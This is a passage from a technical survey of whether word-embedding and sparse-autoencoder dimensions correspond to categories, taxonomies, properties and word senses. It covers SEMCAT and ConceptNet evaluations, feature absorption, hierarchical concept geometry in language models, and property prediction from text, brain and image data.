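| Word2Sense | 2,250 | 34.1 | – | 12.9% |
| OIWE | 300 | 35.5 | – | 32.6% |
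| BiImp with a weight of 0.2 | 300 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 79.7% |
| Roget-trained GloVe | 300 | 57.5 | 11.4 | 80.2% |

(The analogy result for BiImp is an average over several weights up to 0.2.)

Two of the three sparse methods clearly beat the dense baseline, word2vec. OIWE scores 22.7 points higher and Word2Sense 21.3 points higher, both nearly three times word2vec's score. Sparse coding gains only 1.5 points, less than the Parsimax rotation, which doesn't produce any zeros. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't make columns match these categories.

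OIWE and Word2Sense have no negative entries, while sparse coding had some in this comparison. This may partly explain the results, but there were other differences. OIWE was trained on the same Wikipedia text as word2vec, while Word2Sense came pretrained on a larger corpus. Sparse coding had only 1,000 columns, as in SPINE's intrusion test, and it scored low in both tests, possibly for the same reason.

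OIWE and Word2Sense also lost much more on analogies than the rotation did. Andrews's experiments showed that analogies are a hard test for non-negative vectors, so the loss may exaggerate how much information is missing. The gap was smaller on word similarity, where OIWE scored 48.6 and Word2Sense 57.0, compared with 60.7 for word2vec.

The Roget-trained table scores highest at the top end and lowest at the bottom end, where its training assigned no groups. The comparison unfairly favors it over the sparse methods, because thesaurus groups overlap with SEMCAT categories and the sparse methods used no word lists.

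Chance affects the new score more than the old one. A column scores at least 20% if just one of its top 25 words is in any SEMCAT category. SEMCAT covers about 3% of the 229,922 words in the word2vec table, so 25 random words have about an even chance of including a SEMCAT word. If the program ranked the whole vocabulary, random columns would average at least 10%. The results for word2vec and sparse coding are hardly better than that.

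An average of 12.8 also means that at least a third of word2vec's columns have no SEMCAT word among their top 25. Some of these columns may be noise. Others may have a clear theme in words that SEMCAT leaves out, such as surnames or rare technical terms, and the score can't distinguish the two.

The ranking of the methods can depend on the smallest n the program may try. With a minimum of 5, the Roget-trained table was level with the simple projection of GloVe onto the Roget averages. With a minimum of 10, the projection scored 54.0 and the trained table 45.9. The trained table seems to put a few category members very near the top of each column, while the projection ranks more of them high.

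### What the lists leave out

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* argues that a list with enough categories comes close to human judgment, because GloVe's score rose more slowly as the list grew, from 8.4 with 30 categories to 9.8 with 50, 10.8 with 70, 11.4 with 90 and 12.0 with all 110. But the shorter lists all came from SEMCAT, so the slowing shows only that more categories of the same sort would add little. It doesn't show how much a different sort would add. The paper also points out that the number of possible categories is almost unlimited, since people can group the sun, lemons and honey by colour, or snails, tractors and tortoises by speed.

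The scores also depend on which words each category includes. When the group kept only the 40% of words closest to the centre of each category, GloVe scored 8.9 and random numbers 6.7, so GloVe's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2. The random score rose because a single chance match counts for more in a smaller category.

QVEC depends on its list in a similar way. In the paper on QVEC-CCA, Tsvetkov and colleagues replaced the supersenses with 45 part-of-speech tags and tested how well the scores predicted accuracy at parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. The correlation was 0.39 for QVEC and 0.50 for QVEC-CCA. Adding the supersenses to the tags raised QVEC-CCA's correlation to 0.63 but lowered QVEC's to 0.37.

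WordNet's supersenses divide nouns and verbs into classes, but *Adverbs Revisited* (Lee and Camboim de Sá, 2025) points out that every adverb goes into a single class, "adv.all". Adjectives have no hierarchy either, although a 2014 project proposed 13 classes for them. Since QVEC uses only nouns and verbs, it ignores most of the values in a column that represents degree or frequency. It also ignored adjectives such as "cervical" and "congenital", which helped make the body column recognisable.

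According to WordNet's documentation, it has few adverbs because most come straightforwardly from adjectives. Lee and Camboim de Sá object that the adjective doesn't determine the adverb's meaning. "He danced stupidly" describes the dancing, while "Stupidly, he danced" describes the decision to dance. They propose ten classes, including manner, frequency, degree and the speaker's attitude. Two annotators sorted 229 examples into these classes with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.67).

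SEMCAT doesn't fill the gap, because lists that grouped words only by part of speech were removed from it. Suppose an embedding had a column whose top words were "fortunately, sadly, luckily, regrettably". Most readers would see what these words share, and the column would do well in an intrusion test. QVEC would exclude all four words from its calculation, and SEMCAT has no category for them. A knowledge base such as ConceptNet offers many more labels, but a column can still only match a grouping that somebody has recorded.

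## Do dimensions match a knowledge base or a taxonomy?

ConceptNet is a collection of everyday facts, each linking two words or phrases by a named relation. For example, a fact might link "lemon" to "sour" by the relation HasProperty. Any word or phrase that many facts point to can label a dimension, so the labels can be properties, activities and places as well as categories. ConceptNet is also noisier than SEMCAT.

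Balogh, Berend and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, used ConceptNet to label the dimensions of three sparse versions of GloVe. All three have 1,000 dimensions and no negative entries, and they differ only in where their atoms come from. In the first, the atoms and codes were learned together by sparse coding. In the second, the atoms are the centres of 1,000 clusters of GloVe vectors. In the third, they are the vectors of actual words, chosen by starting with the most frequent word and repeatedly adding the word whose vector was closest to perpendicular to all those already chosen.

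### Choosing a label

The program treats each dimension as a set of active words and each concept as the set of words that ConceptNet links to it. It then measures how much the two sets overlap beyond chance, using normalised positive pointwise mutual information:

NPPMI(c, b) = max( 0, ln[ P(c, b) / (P(c) P(b)) ] / −ln P(c, b) )

Here P(c) is the share of words linked to concept c, P(b) is the share for which dimension b is active, and P(c, b) is the share for which both are true. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they overlap no more than chance would predict. Suppose that a vocabulary has 1,000 words and a dimension is active for 50 of them:

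| Concept | Words linked to it | Of these, active | Expected by chance | NPPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.59 |
| food | 200 | 35 | 10 | 0.37 |
| colour | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The dimension gets the label "fruit", although more of its active words are linked to "food". "Fruit" scores higher because it is a narrower concept, so its overlap with the dimension is less likely to occur by chance.

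Several dimensions can get the same label, and a dimension gets none if all its scores are 0. The program adds any concepts that are nearly interchangeable with the highest-scoring one, so labels come in small groups such as "farm, farmer". A dimension has about 2.5 labels on average. This method uses every active word, while the SEMCAT scores use only a column's highest and lowest words. However, it counts a word with a tiny value as much as the word with the highest value.

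### Precision and recall on held-out words

To measure precision, Balogh and colleagues took the 50 words with the largest values on each dimension and checked which of them ConceptNet links to the dimension's label. Their measure, mean average precision, is higher when the linked words are near the top of the list. A dimension without a label scores 0.

For recall, they hid 40% of each concept's words, about 40 per concept, and chose the labels using the other 60%. They then counted the hidden words in two ways. If a dimension labelled "fruit" is active for 12 of 40 hidden fruit words, its recall is 0.30. If a second "fruit" dimension is active for 10 of them, four of which are also among the first 12, the two together reach 18 words, so the recall for the concept is 0.45. The combined score in this table is the harmonic mean of the precision and the recall of single dimensions:

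| | Learned atoms | Cluster centres | Nearly orthogonal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active dimensions for the average word | 52.9 | 19.4 | 59.6 |
| Combined score | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.117 |
| Mean recall by concept | 0.498 | 0.450 | 0.497 |

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is never below the smaller of the two, so at least one of them is at most 0.105 in the first table, 0.072 in the second, and 0.117 in the third.

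Gaps in ConceptNet account for some of the low scores. One dimension labelled "car" had "tesla" among its top words, and one labelled "greek mythology" had "juno", the Roman counterpart of Hera. ConceptNet links neither word to the label, so both counted as errors. Other labels were wrong. In the table with learned atoms, another "greek mythology" dimension had the top words "porgy, tchaikovsky, bluebeard, falstaff, ariadne", which relate to opera.

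Recall by concept is much higher, partly because it pools all the dimensions with the same label. For about half of the hidden words, at least one of these dimensions is active. In the table with learned atoms, the average dimension is active for 5.3% of all words. If a concept had five such dimensions and they were active at random, at least one would be active for about 24% of its hidden words. A recall of 50% is therefore probably well above chance, but it is weak evidence about any single coordinate.

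Balogh and colleagues also lowered the sparsity penalty in the table with learned atoms, so the average word had 187 active dimensions instead of 53. This raised recall and lowered precision. The change is partly automatic, because a dimension active for 19% of all words will include more members of any category and more words from outside it.

The nearly orthogonal words had a slightly better combined score than the learned atoms, which suggests that learning the atoms adds little to the match with ConceptNet. These experiments can't show whether sparsity itself helps, because all three tables are sparse.

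### Path lengths in ConceptNet

A second test needs no labels. If a dimension's top words belong together, only a few links in ConceptNet should separate them. For each dimension, Balogh and colleagues took the ten words with the largest values and ten random words with a value of zero, and compared the average path length between pairs in the two groups. They found each path by searching outward from both words, link by link, until the searches met.

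Each of the three sets had 1,000 dimensions. The top words were closer together than the zero-valued words on 657 dimensions with learned atoms, 667 made from cluster centres and 731 made from nearly orthogonal words, where chance would give about half. The zero-valued words were closer together on 300, 299 and 238 dimensions, and the rest were ties or needed too much memory. If some dimensions always pass this test and the others pass or fail equally often, about 37% of the dimensions with learned atoms would group related words, compared with about 51% of those made from nearly orthogonal words.

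One of the clearest dimensions had the top words "maize, crops, wheat, grain, crop, soybean, sugarcane, corn, livestock, cotton" and the label "farm, farmer". Its top words were 1.87 links apart on average, compared with 3.96 for its zero-valued words. Dimension 609 in the same table was a failure. Its top words were "contiguity, plume, maghreb, tchaikovsky, acuminate, maglev, trnava, interminably, snowboarder, convalesce", and they were farther apart (4.04 links) than its zero-valued words (3.64).

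Dimensions with shorter paths between their top words also tended to have better precision and recall (correlations between −0.53 and −0.60). But both tests depend on ConceptNet, so its gaps would lower both scores. The paths can also be misleading. One ran from "trad" to "volcanologist" through "music" and "rock", because "rock" has two meanings.

Short paths also don't show which kind of relation connects the words. Nine of the ten farm words are about crops and the other is "livestock", though all ten refer to things found on a farm. A taxonomy such as WordNet is stricter, but every category lies inside larger ones, which is a problem that a loose collection of facts doesn't have.

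### Fitting a tree into a flat list

As Dorrell's theorem about sparse coding implies, a sparsity penalty works against having a complete column at every level of a taxonomy. A flat list of columns can repeat "animal" on every dog word or leave it out. Here are three ways to code four animals:

| | Both levels | Absorption | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| labrador | animal, dog | dog | dog |
| poodle | animal, dog | dog | dog |
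| eagle | animal | animal | bird |
| trout | animal | animal | fish |
| Active entries | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Recall of the animal column | 4/4 | 2/4 | no such column |

The first version matches the taxonomy but needs two more active entries than the others.

Researchers who study language models call the last two versions feature absorption and feature splitting. In feature splitting, several narrower units in a larger autoencoder replace a broad unit from a smaller one, as when "algebra" and "geometry" replace "math". In feature absorption, the broad unit remains but doesn't activate for some members of its category, because narrower units activate for them instead. Splitting is fairly harmless, since a reader can see what the narrower units stand for and add them together. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad unit's top words still look right.

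Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced absorption in an artificial setting. They made vectors by adding up four features with directions at right angles, and trained an autoencoder with four units on them. When the features occurred independently, each unit learned one feature perfectly. They then let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". The unit for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present. The atom of the unit for feature 1 became the sum of both features' directions, so the autoencoder could still rebuild the vector with one active unit instead of two.

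Chanin and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models, using first letters as the categories because the right answer is known for every word. One autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B had a unit that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active for most words starting with S but not for "short", which had its own unit. The atom of the "short" unit pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction; its cosine with that direction was about a fifth of the main unit's. But the "short" unit's value was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off made the model worse at naming the first letter of "short", but had little effect if they first removed the S direction from its atom.

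They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. It was more common in autoencoders with more units and in those with fewer active units. Letter units tended to have high precision and low recall in the sparser autoencoders, and low precision and high recall in the denser ones, much as Balogh and colleagues found for GloVe and ConceptNet. First letters are not semantic categories, but the explanation requires only that one feature always comes with another, as being a dog always comes with being an animal.

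### Does the broad column come back?

More units don't always mean more absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 units on the vectors of two models that embed whole texts. They also used first letters, with "starts with a" as the broad category and pairs of letters as the narrow ones. This table gives the recall of four units for inputs that begin with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as":

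| | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 units: the "a" unit | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 units: the "a" unit | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 units: the "ab" unit | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 units: the "ap" unit | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |

The larger autoencoder had new units for "ab" and "ap", and its "a" unit no longer responded to most of the corresponding inputs. In still larger autoencoders, the best unit for "a" improved again. Peng and colleagues had predicted this improvement from a theory that a fixed set of features underlies the vectors and that larger autoencoders recover more of the set, starting with the most common features. They also tested hierarchies of cities and of biological species. On average, the autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 units matched every level best.

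The larger autoencoders could also have more active units per text, 128 instead of 32. When the researchers allowed 128 in the small ones too, the dip for "a" disappeared. Too strict a sparsity limit may therefore be the main cause of the lost broad units, which is consistent with the effect of sparsity that Chanin and colleagues measured. With a top-k rule and a generous k, an "animal" unit can be active without adding a penalty. In the largest autoencoder for one of the models, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of one broad and one narrow unit. One chain ran from "Food" through "Potatoes" to "Hash browns / rosti".

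A penalty can also push the other way, so that only the broad column survives. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this is cheaper. Let v be the direction of a parent category and v + αrᵢ the direction of child i, where v and all the rᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose that an input contains k children and that each active unit costs λ. Coding every child separately rebuilds the input exactly and costs λk. Using only the parent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

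λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three children and α² = 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.75. The parent has a lower loss than the three children at λ = 1 (2.5 versus 3), but a higher one at λ = 0.6 (2.1 versus 1.8).

A passage may mention apples, bananas and pears together, but a row of a word embedding usually contains one child, since "labrador" is one kind of dog. This means k = 1, and there is no threshold. The loss is λ for the child column alone, λ + α² for the parent column alone, and 2λ for the parent column plus a separate column for the difference. If the table has enough columns, the code with the lowest loss for "labrador" again leaves the parent column at zero.

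Zhang and colleagues tested their formula on families of WordNet nouns in autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family, they measured how much better the autoencoder's atoms matched the parent's direction than the children's directions. On families they had not used to design the measure, the results followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Families with randomly swapped children did not show this pattern. But the two layers needed different measures, and the researchers developed both only after family size had distorted the test they had originally registered. The formula's prediction was weaker in layer 9 and failed in layer 3. Adding a parent's direction to the model's internal vectors made words for that category more likely, but adding a child's direction had the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that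 the model has a separate parent unit.

### A taxonomy as a set of directions

A table can contain a taxonomy even if its columns don't show it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for one in the output table of Gemma 2B. This table has one vector per token, like a word embedding, and the model uses it to score each possible next token. They proposed that each category has a vector, and that a set of sibling categories such as mammals, birds and fish forms a region with their three vectors as its corners. They also derived a rule for parents and children:

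animal · (bird − animal) = 0

In other words, the direction that distinguishes birds from other animals is at right angles to the direction that represents animals. For example, animal could be (1, 0, 0), bird (1, 1, 0) and mammal (1, 0, 1). The first column is active for all animals and the other two mark the subcategories, so this version of the toy table keeps both levels.

If the argument is right, adding the animal vector to the model's internal state should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. Park and colleagues tested this with the difference between the animal and plant vectors. On average, adding it raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The change for reptile and mammal words varied from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

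"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" estimates vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each noun category, it fits the vector to 70% of the category's words and scales the results so that members should score 1 and other words 0. The remaining 30% scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to 0, as predicted.

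*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this geometry appears almost everywhere. Park and colleagues whitened the table before measuring any angles, and whitening tends to put vectors at right angles to each other. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The critique reports similar plots for nonsense categories and even for an untrained table of random numbers.

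A small example shows how this can happen. Take three tokens a, b and c whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and declare that all three are "bleggs" and that a is also a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, blegg is (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with lant is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. Therefore blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, although the categories mean nothing. (The critique adds the members' vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but Park and colleagues' scaling corresponds to the average.)

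In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to new ones. When a random category replaced the true parent, the cosines were far from 0, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. Shuffling the vectors among the tokens still left the cosines near 0, because the words in a child category were still a subset of the words in its parent. The researchers then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. The shuffled vectors then gave cosines of around −0.2, while the cosines for the original vectors stayed near 0. The first experiments would not have been enough to show that meaning contributes to the geometry, and this last control is the best evidence that it does.

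The geometry may still come from simple word counts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often in text. They modelled a score for this, close to pointwise mutual information, as

f(d) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235d)

for two words that are d steps apart. The score is 0.57 for neighbours such as "tree" and "plant", 0.17 at two steps and 0.05 at three. Vectors built from these scores alone reproduced the near-right angles between parents and differences. A language model therefore doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to produce them.

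The model also predicts the principal components of the word vectors in a small taxonomy. For seven words about organisms, the first component should be roughly the same for every word, and the second should separate plants from animals. The third and fourth should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. A word2vec-style embedding and Gemma's output table both showed this pattern. Nava and Wyart then sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet, and the leading components matched the predictions much better than in shuffled tables.

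This is good evidence that ordinary embeddings contain taxonomies, but it doesn't show that single coordinates match categories. A component that is positive for animals and negative for plants marks a contrast, and words for vehicles could have any value on it. In the model, the split between birds and fish is as strong as the split between flowers and trees, so PCA can return any rotation of the two components, which makes their axes arbitrary, like those of dense embeddings. The researchers also computed the components from the words of one small tree at a time, whereas the columns of an embedding have to represent the whole vocabulary.

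The levels of a taxonomy are also only loosely connected inside language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that changed a model's internal vector for "Tokyo" so that the model placed the city in France instead of Japan. If the levels were tightly linked, the model should also have placed Tokyo in Western Europe and Europe. Across four models and several kinds of hierarchy, the best method produced the right changes at a rate of 0.30 to 0.45.

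### Autoencoders with a built-in tree

If a flat list of units tends to lose the upper levels of a taxonomy, one can build those levels into the autoencoder. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave every unit of a top-k autoencoder a small autoencoder with 16 or 64 sub-units. The small autoencoder runs only if its parent unit is active, and at most one of its sub-units can be active at a time. The code for "corgi" is then the "dog" unit plus a sub-unit for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, as in Park and colleagues' geometry. Training also penalises the error when only the parent units rebuild the vector, so that the parent units have to be meaningful without their sub-units.

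A hierarchical autoencoder trained on a billion vectors from Gemma 2 2B had a parent unit that responded to marriage in several languages, with sub-units for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The engagement sub-unit also responded to a proposed tie-up between Oracle and another company, so it was broader than its label. The autoencoder reconstructed the vectors better than a flat one at every size tested. Some of this gain may come from the many extra sub-units, and the gain doesn't show that the hierarchy matches one that people would draw.

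The usual test of whether one unit is the parent of another is activation coverage, which measures how often the parent is active when the child is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that unrelated pairs can pass this test. One unit was active for a fifth of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet it counted as the parent of many narrow units because it was nearly always active when they were. Another unit responded to time words such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning", but one of its supposed children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", for which the time unit had only low, stray values.

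Cao and colleagues therefore also required the atoms of both the parent and the child to point partly in the direction that best separates the child's inputs from all others. They found this direction by training a simple classifier. The time unit fails this requirement for the political words but meets it for two narrower units about time.

Their own autoencoder, Tree SAE, enforces both conditions. A child can be active only if its parent is, and each level has to improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it. During training, inactive children are moved to parents whose reconstruction needs more improvement. Tree SAE learned many more pairs that met both conditions than earlier autoencoders did, though the comparison favours it because it was trained to meet them. On absorption, splitting and reconstruction, it did about as well as or better than Matryoshka autoencoders, which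 encourage broad units by making small subsets of the units reconstruct the vector on their own.

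## Do dimensions carry categories, topics, properties or word senses?

A taxonomy captures only one of the ways words belong together. Dog, cat and horse form a taxonomic group because each is a kind of animal. Theorem, exam and professor share a topic because they appear in the same texts, though they are not kinds of one thing. Lemon, canary and sulphur share a property, being yellow, but little else. "Slowly", "often" and "very" share a grammatical class. A dimension for any of these groups could be coherent, but only the animal dimension would match a taxonomy.

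The table below sorts some published top-word lists by what the words have in common. Two lists come from columns learned from text and brain recordings in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning* (Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues, 2014). Three come from sparse coding in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016), and the last comes from the Parsimax rotation of word2vec.

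| Top words | Source | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| ankle, elbow, knee | Fyshe and colleagues | Category: body parts |
| bathroom, balcony, kitchen | Fyshe and colleagues | Category: parts of a home |
| instagram, twitter, facebook, tumblr | Arora and colleagues | Category: online platforms |
| stakes, thoroughbred, guineas, preakness | Arora and colleagues | Topic: horse racing |
| slapping, pulling, plucking, squeezing | Arora and colleagues | Category and grammar: hand movements, all ending in -ing |
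| that, which, when, where, but | Parsimax rotation | Grammatical class |

A single list can mix members of a category with words that only share their topic. The list of platforms also includes "tweets", which are messages. Another of Arora and colleagues' lists starts with "conferences, meetings, seminars, workshops" and later includes the verb "organizes". None of the six lists groups things by a property such as being yellow. Six lists are too few to show that columns for properties are rare, but tests using properties that people name also suggest that they are.

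### Properties that people list

Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, used a dataset in which people had written down properties of 541 concrete nouns. They chose 20 properties that applied to at least 25 nouns each. Seven were taxonomic, such as "a bird", and 13 were attributive, such as "is yellow". For each property, they trained a linear classifier on the word vectors of some of the nouns and tested it on the rest. The score is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

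| Property | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| a bird | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| a fruit | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| clothing | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Average of 7 taxonomic properties | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| is dangerous | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| is large | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| is round | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| is yellow | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Average of 13 attributive properties | 0.34 | 0.31 |

A classifier that labeled every noun positive would score about 0.14 on a typical taxonomic property and 0.20 on a typical attributive one. The vectors therefore contain some information about attributes, but not much. The classifier trained on the vectors could combine all 300 columns, so a single column is unlikely to do better.

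Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that categories are easier because each one combines several attributes. Animals have legs and mouths, make sounds and can die, and each of these facts shows up in text. White things may have only their colour in common. To check this, they found the five other properties that correlated best with each property across the nouns. The average correlation was 0.62 for taxonomic properties and 0.32 for attributive ones.

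Two choices in the experiment made the gap larger. The researchers dropped attributes that coincide with a category, such as "has feathers", which would have been about as easy to predict as "a bird". The results therefore apply to attributes that cut across categories. The researchers also counted a noun as having an attribute only if at least five people had mentioned it, so a noun could be a negative example just because too few people thought to mention its colour or size.

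### Adding brains and pictures

Text may mention obvious attributes too rarely, since writers have little reason to say that a banana is yellow. One remedy is to add another source of information. Fyshe and colleagues extended NNSE, the non-negative sparse coding method from 2012, so that each word's code has to rebuild two vectors:

Σᵢ |Xᵢ − AᵢD|² + Σᵢ |Yᵢ − AᵢB|² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|

Here Xᵢ is the text vector of word i, Yᵢ is a recording of a person's brain activity while they view the word, and D and B are separate dictionaries for the text vectors and the recordings. The first sum covers about 17,000 words, and the second covers only the 60 nouns with recordings. Both sums use the same codes A, so two nouns that produce similar brain activity tend to get similar codes.

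The researchers then collected answers to 218 questions about the 60 nouns, such as "Is it alive?" and "Can it bend?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Distances between nouns in the joint embedding matched distances in these answers better than those in a text-only version did. This result is evidence about whole vectors. For single columns, the researchers could only give examples. The atom for "ankle, elbow, knee" had high weights in brain areas known to respond to words for body parts, and the atom for "buffet, brunch, lunch" had high weights in an area linked to taste.

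Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data*, used the same method with pictures in place of brain recordings. The picture vectors came from a neural network for recognising objects, averaged over up to 1,000 images per word. The researchers then predicted properties from lists that people had written. These are average F-scores, multiplied by 100:

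| Vectors | Columns | Taxonomic | Functional | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1,000 | 61.5 | 37.2 | 35.9 |
| GloVe, sparse | 200 | 59.5 | 34.6 | 35.1 |
| Pictures | 6,144 | 45.8 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| GloVe and pictures, side by side | 7,144 | 64.5 | 38.4 | 36.7 |
| GloVe and pictures, sparse | 200 | 64.9 | 38.0 | 40.3 |

Taxonomic properties were again the easiest to predict in every row. Surprisingly, text alone predicted visual properties better than pictures alone. The joint sparse vectors predicted visual properties best, and they had 200 columns, while the two dense tables side by side had 7,144. But adding pictures improved on sparse GloVe by only about five points, and visual properties remained far behind taxonomic ones. A lack of pictures in the training data therefore explains only part of the problem.

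### Attributes that people rate

Ratings can capture properties that nobody thinks to mention, because people have to score every word on every attribute. Binder's ratings cover 535 words and 65 attributes, and several groups have trained regressions to predict them from word2vec or GloVe vectors. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* does the same with BERT vectors, averaged over all of a word's occurrences in a historical collection of American English.

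A linear map predicted attributes for unseen words with a mean squared error of 0.57, or a typical error of about 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 6. A network with four hidden layers did worse, with mean squared errors of 0.65 to 0.69, probably because 535 words are few to train on. Each predicted attribute is a weighted sum of BERT's 768 columns, so, as with the Roget averages and the SEMCAT weights, it is a direction in the dense space rather than one of its axes.

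The named coordinates show how a word's meaning changes. Between the 1910s and the 2000s, "plane" rose on Motion, Audition and Path as its main sense shifted from a flat surface to an aircraft. "Terrific" fell on Harm and Fearful and rose on Happy. The method also detects changes in a word's typical contexts that wouldn't count as changes in its dictionary meaning. For example, "explorer" became less human because of the browser Internet Explorer.

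On a standard test with 37 words, the mapped vectors' rankings of the amount of change had a correlation of 0.667 with human judgments, against 0.645 for the original BERT vectors. The difference means little with so few words, but going from 768 unnamed columns to 65 named ones evidently did not make the rankings worse.

### Dimensions learned from people's choices

Binder and colleagues chose their attributes beforehand, whereas the dimensions that Hebart and colleagues published in 2020 were learned by a program from people's judgments. This makes them a useful benchmark for embeddings made from text. People saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. From about 1.46 million such choices among 1,854 objects, the program learned a sparse, non-negative vector for each object, so that the two objects left together had a large dot product. With only 49 dimensions, it predicted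 people's choices almost as well as their consistency allowed.

Some of these dimensions match categories, such as animals, food and clothing. Others represent materials, such as metal and wood, or properties such as being colourful, round or long and thin. People's dimensions therefore seem to include both categories and properties shared across categories, and those properties are the ones that text embeddings capture worst. The photographs probably made people more likely to notice such properties, for example that a lemon and a canary are the same colour. Colour and shape might have mattered less with printed words.

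A column for round things would get a low score on WordNet's supersenses although people use such a dimension when they compare objects.

### A word as a sum of senses

Many words have several meanings, unlike the objects in Hebart and colleagues' photographs, which have one each. In Fyshe and colleagues' example, the strongest NNSE columns for "chair" have the top words "chairs, seating, couches", "mattress, futon, mattresses" and "supervisor, coordinator, advisor". The last column matches the sense of a person who chairs a meeting.

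Arora and colleagues explain why a single vector can hold several senses. Their model of text assumes that a writer's subject is a vector that drifts slowly, and that words whose vectors point in a similar direction are likely to appear. It follows that a word's vector is roughly a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of its surroundings. The average over all occurrences of a word is a weighted average over its senses, so the vector is too. If "tie" were a garment in 75 of 100 occurrences and a drawn match in the other 25, then

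tie ≈ 0.75 × tie (garment) + 0.25 × tie (match)

To test this, the researchers replaced both words of each randomly chosen pair in the text with one invented word. The vector learned for the invented word had an average cosine of about 0.9 with the predicted sum when there were ten pairs. It was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

The equation alone doesn't reveal the senses, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. The researchers therefore used sparse coding on all the words at once, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five for each word. The garment sense of "tie" then has to use the same atom as shirts and trousers. They call these directions "atoms of discourse". "Tie" received these five:

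- trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt
- season, teams, winning, league
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching
- wires, cables, wiring, electrical
- operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto

The first atom is about the garment, but the next two both concern sport, and the one about opera looks like a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong. Allowing more than five atoms made this worse, because the extra ones had small weights and were hard to distinguish from noise. Rare senses are also hard to distinguish from noise, because a sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences, so a rare sense has a small weight.

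These atoms are far more selective than the columns of the recoded GloVe. The average atom is active for at most about 170 words, compared with 9,000 for the average column. The estimate for atoms follows from the limit of five atoms per word and a vocabulary of roughly 67,000, the size implied by the experiment with invented words.

The team also compared the method with people in a test it called a police lineup. The test used 200 words with 704 senses from WordNet, each sense described by eight related words. One sense of "bat", for example, was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". For each word, the program or person saw 20 senses and had to pick out the word's true senses, of which there were 3.5 on average. When the program chose four, its precision was 65% and its recall 75%, about the same as for graduate students who were not native English speakers. Choosing at random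 would give a precision of about 18%.

Besides using the atoms, the program compared each sense with the word's full vector, because 2,000 atoms are too coarse for WordNet's many senses. The result shows that dense vectors hold information about senses, but not that each atom corresponds to a single sense.

### Columns made to be senses

*Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) cites an earlier study to argue that the sums do not hold on real data, and also objects that the weights can be negative or much larger than 1. (Arora and colleagues found that most weights were positive even though they did not require it.) The *Word2Sense* method never forms a dense vector. It treats all the neighbours of a word as one document and runs a topic model with 3,000 topics. It then merges near-identical topics, leaving 2,250, and keeps each word's 75 largest entries. These sum to 1,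 so each entry gives the share of the word's use that falls under one topic.

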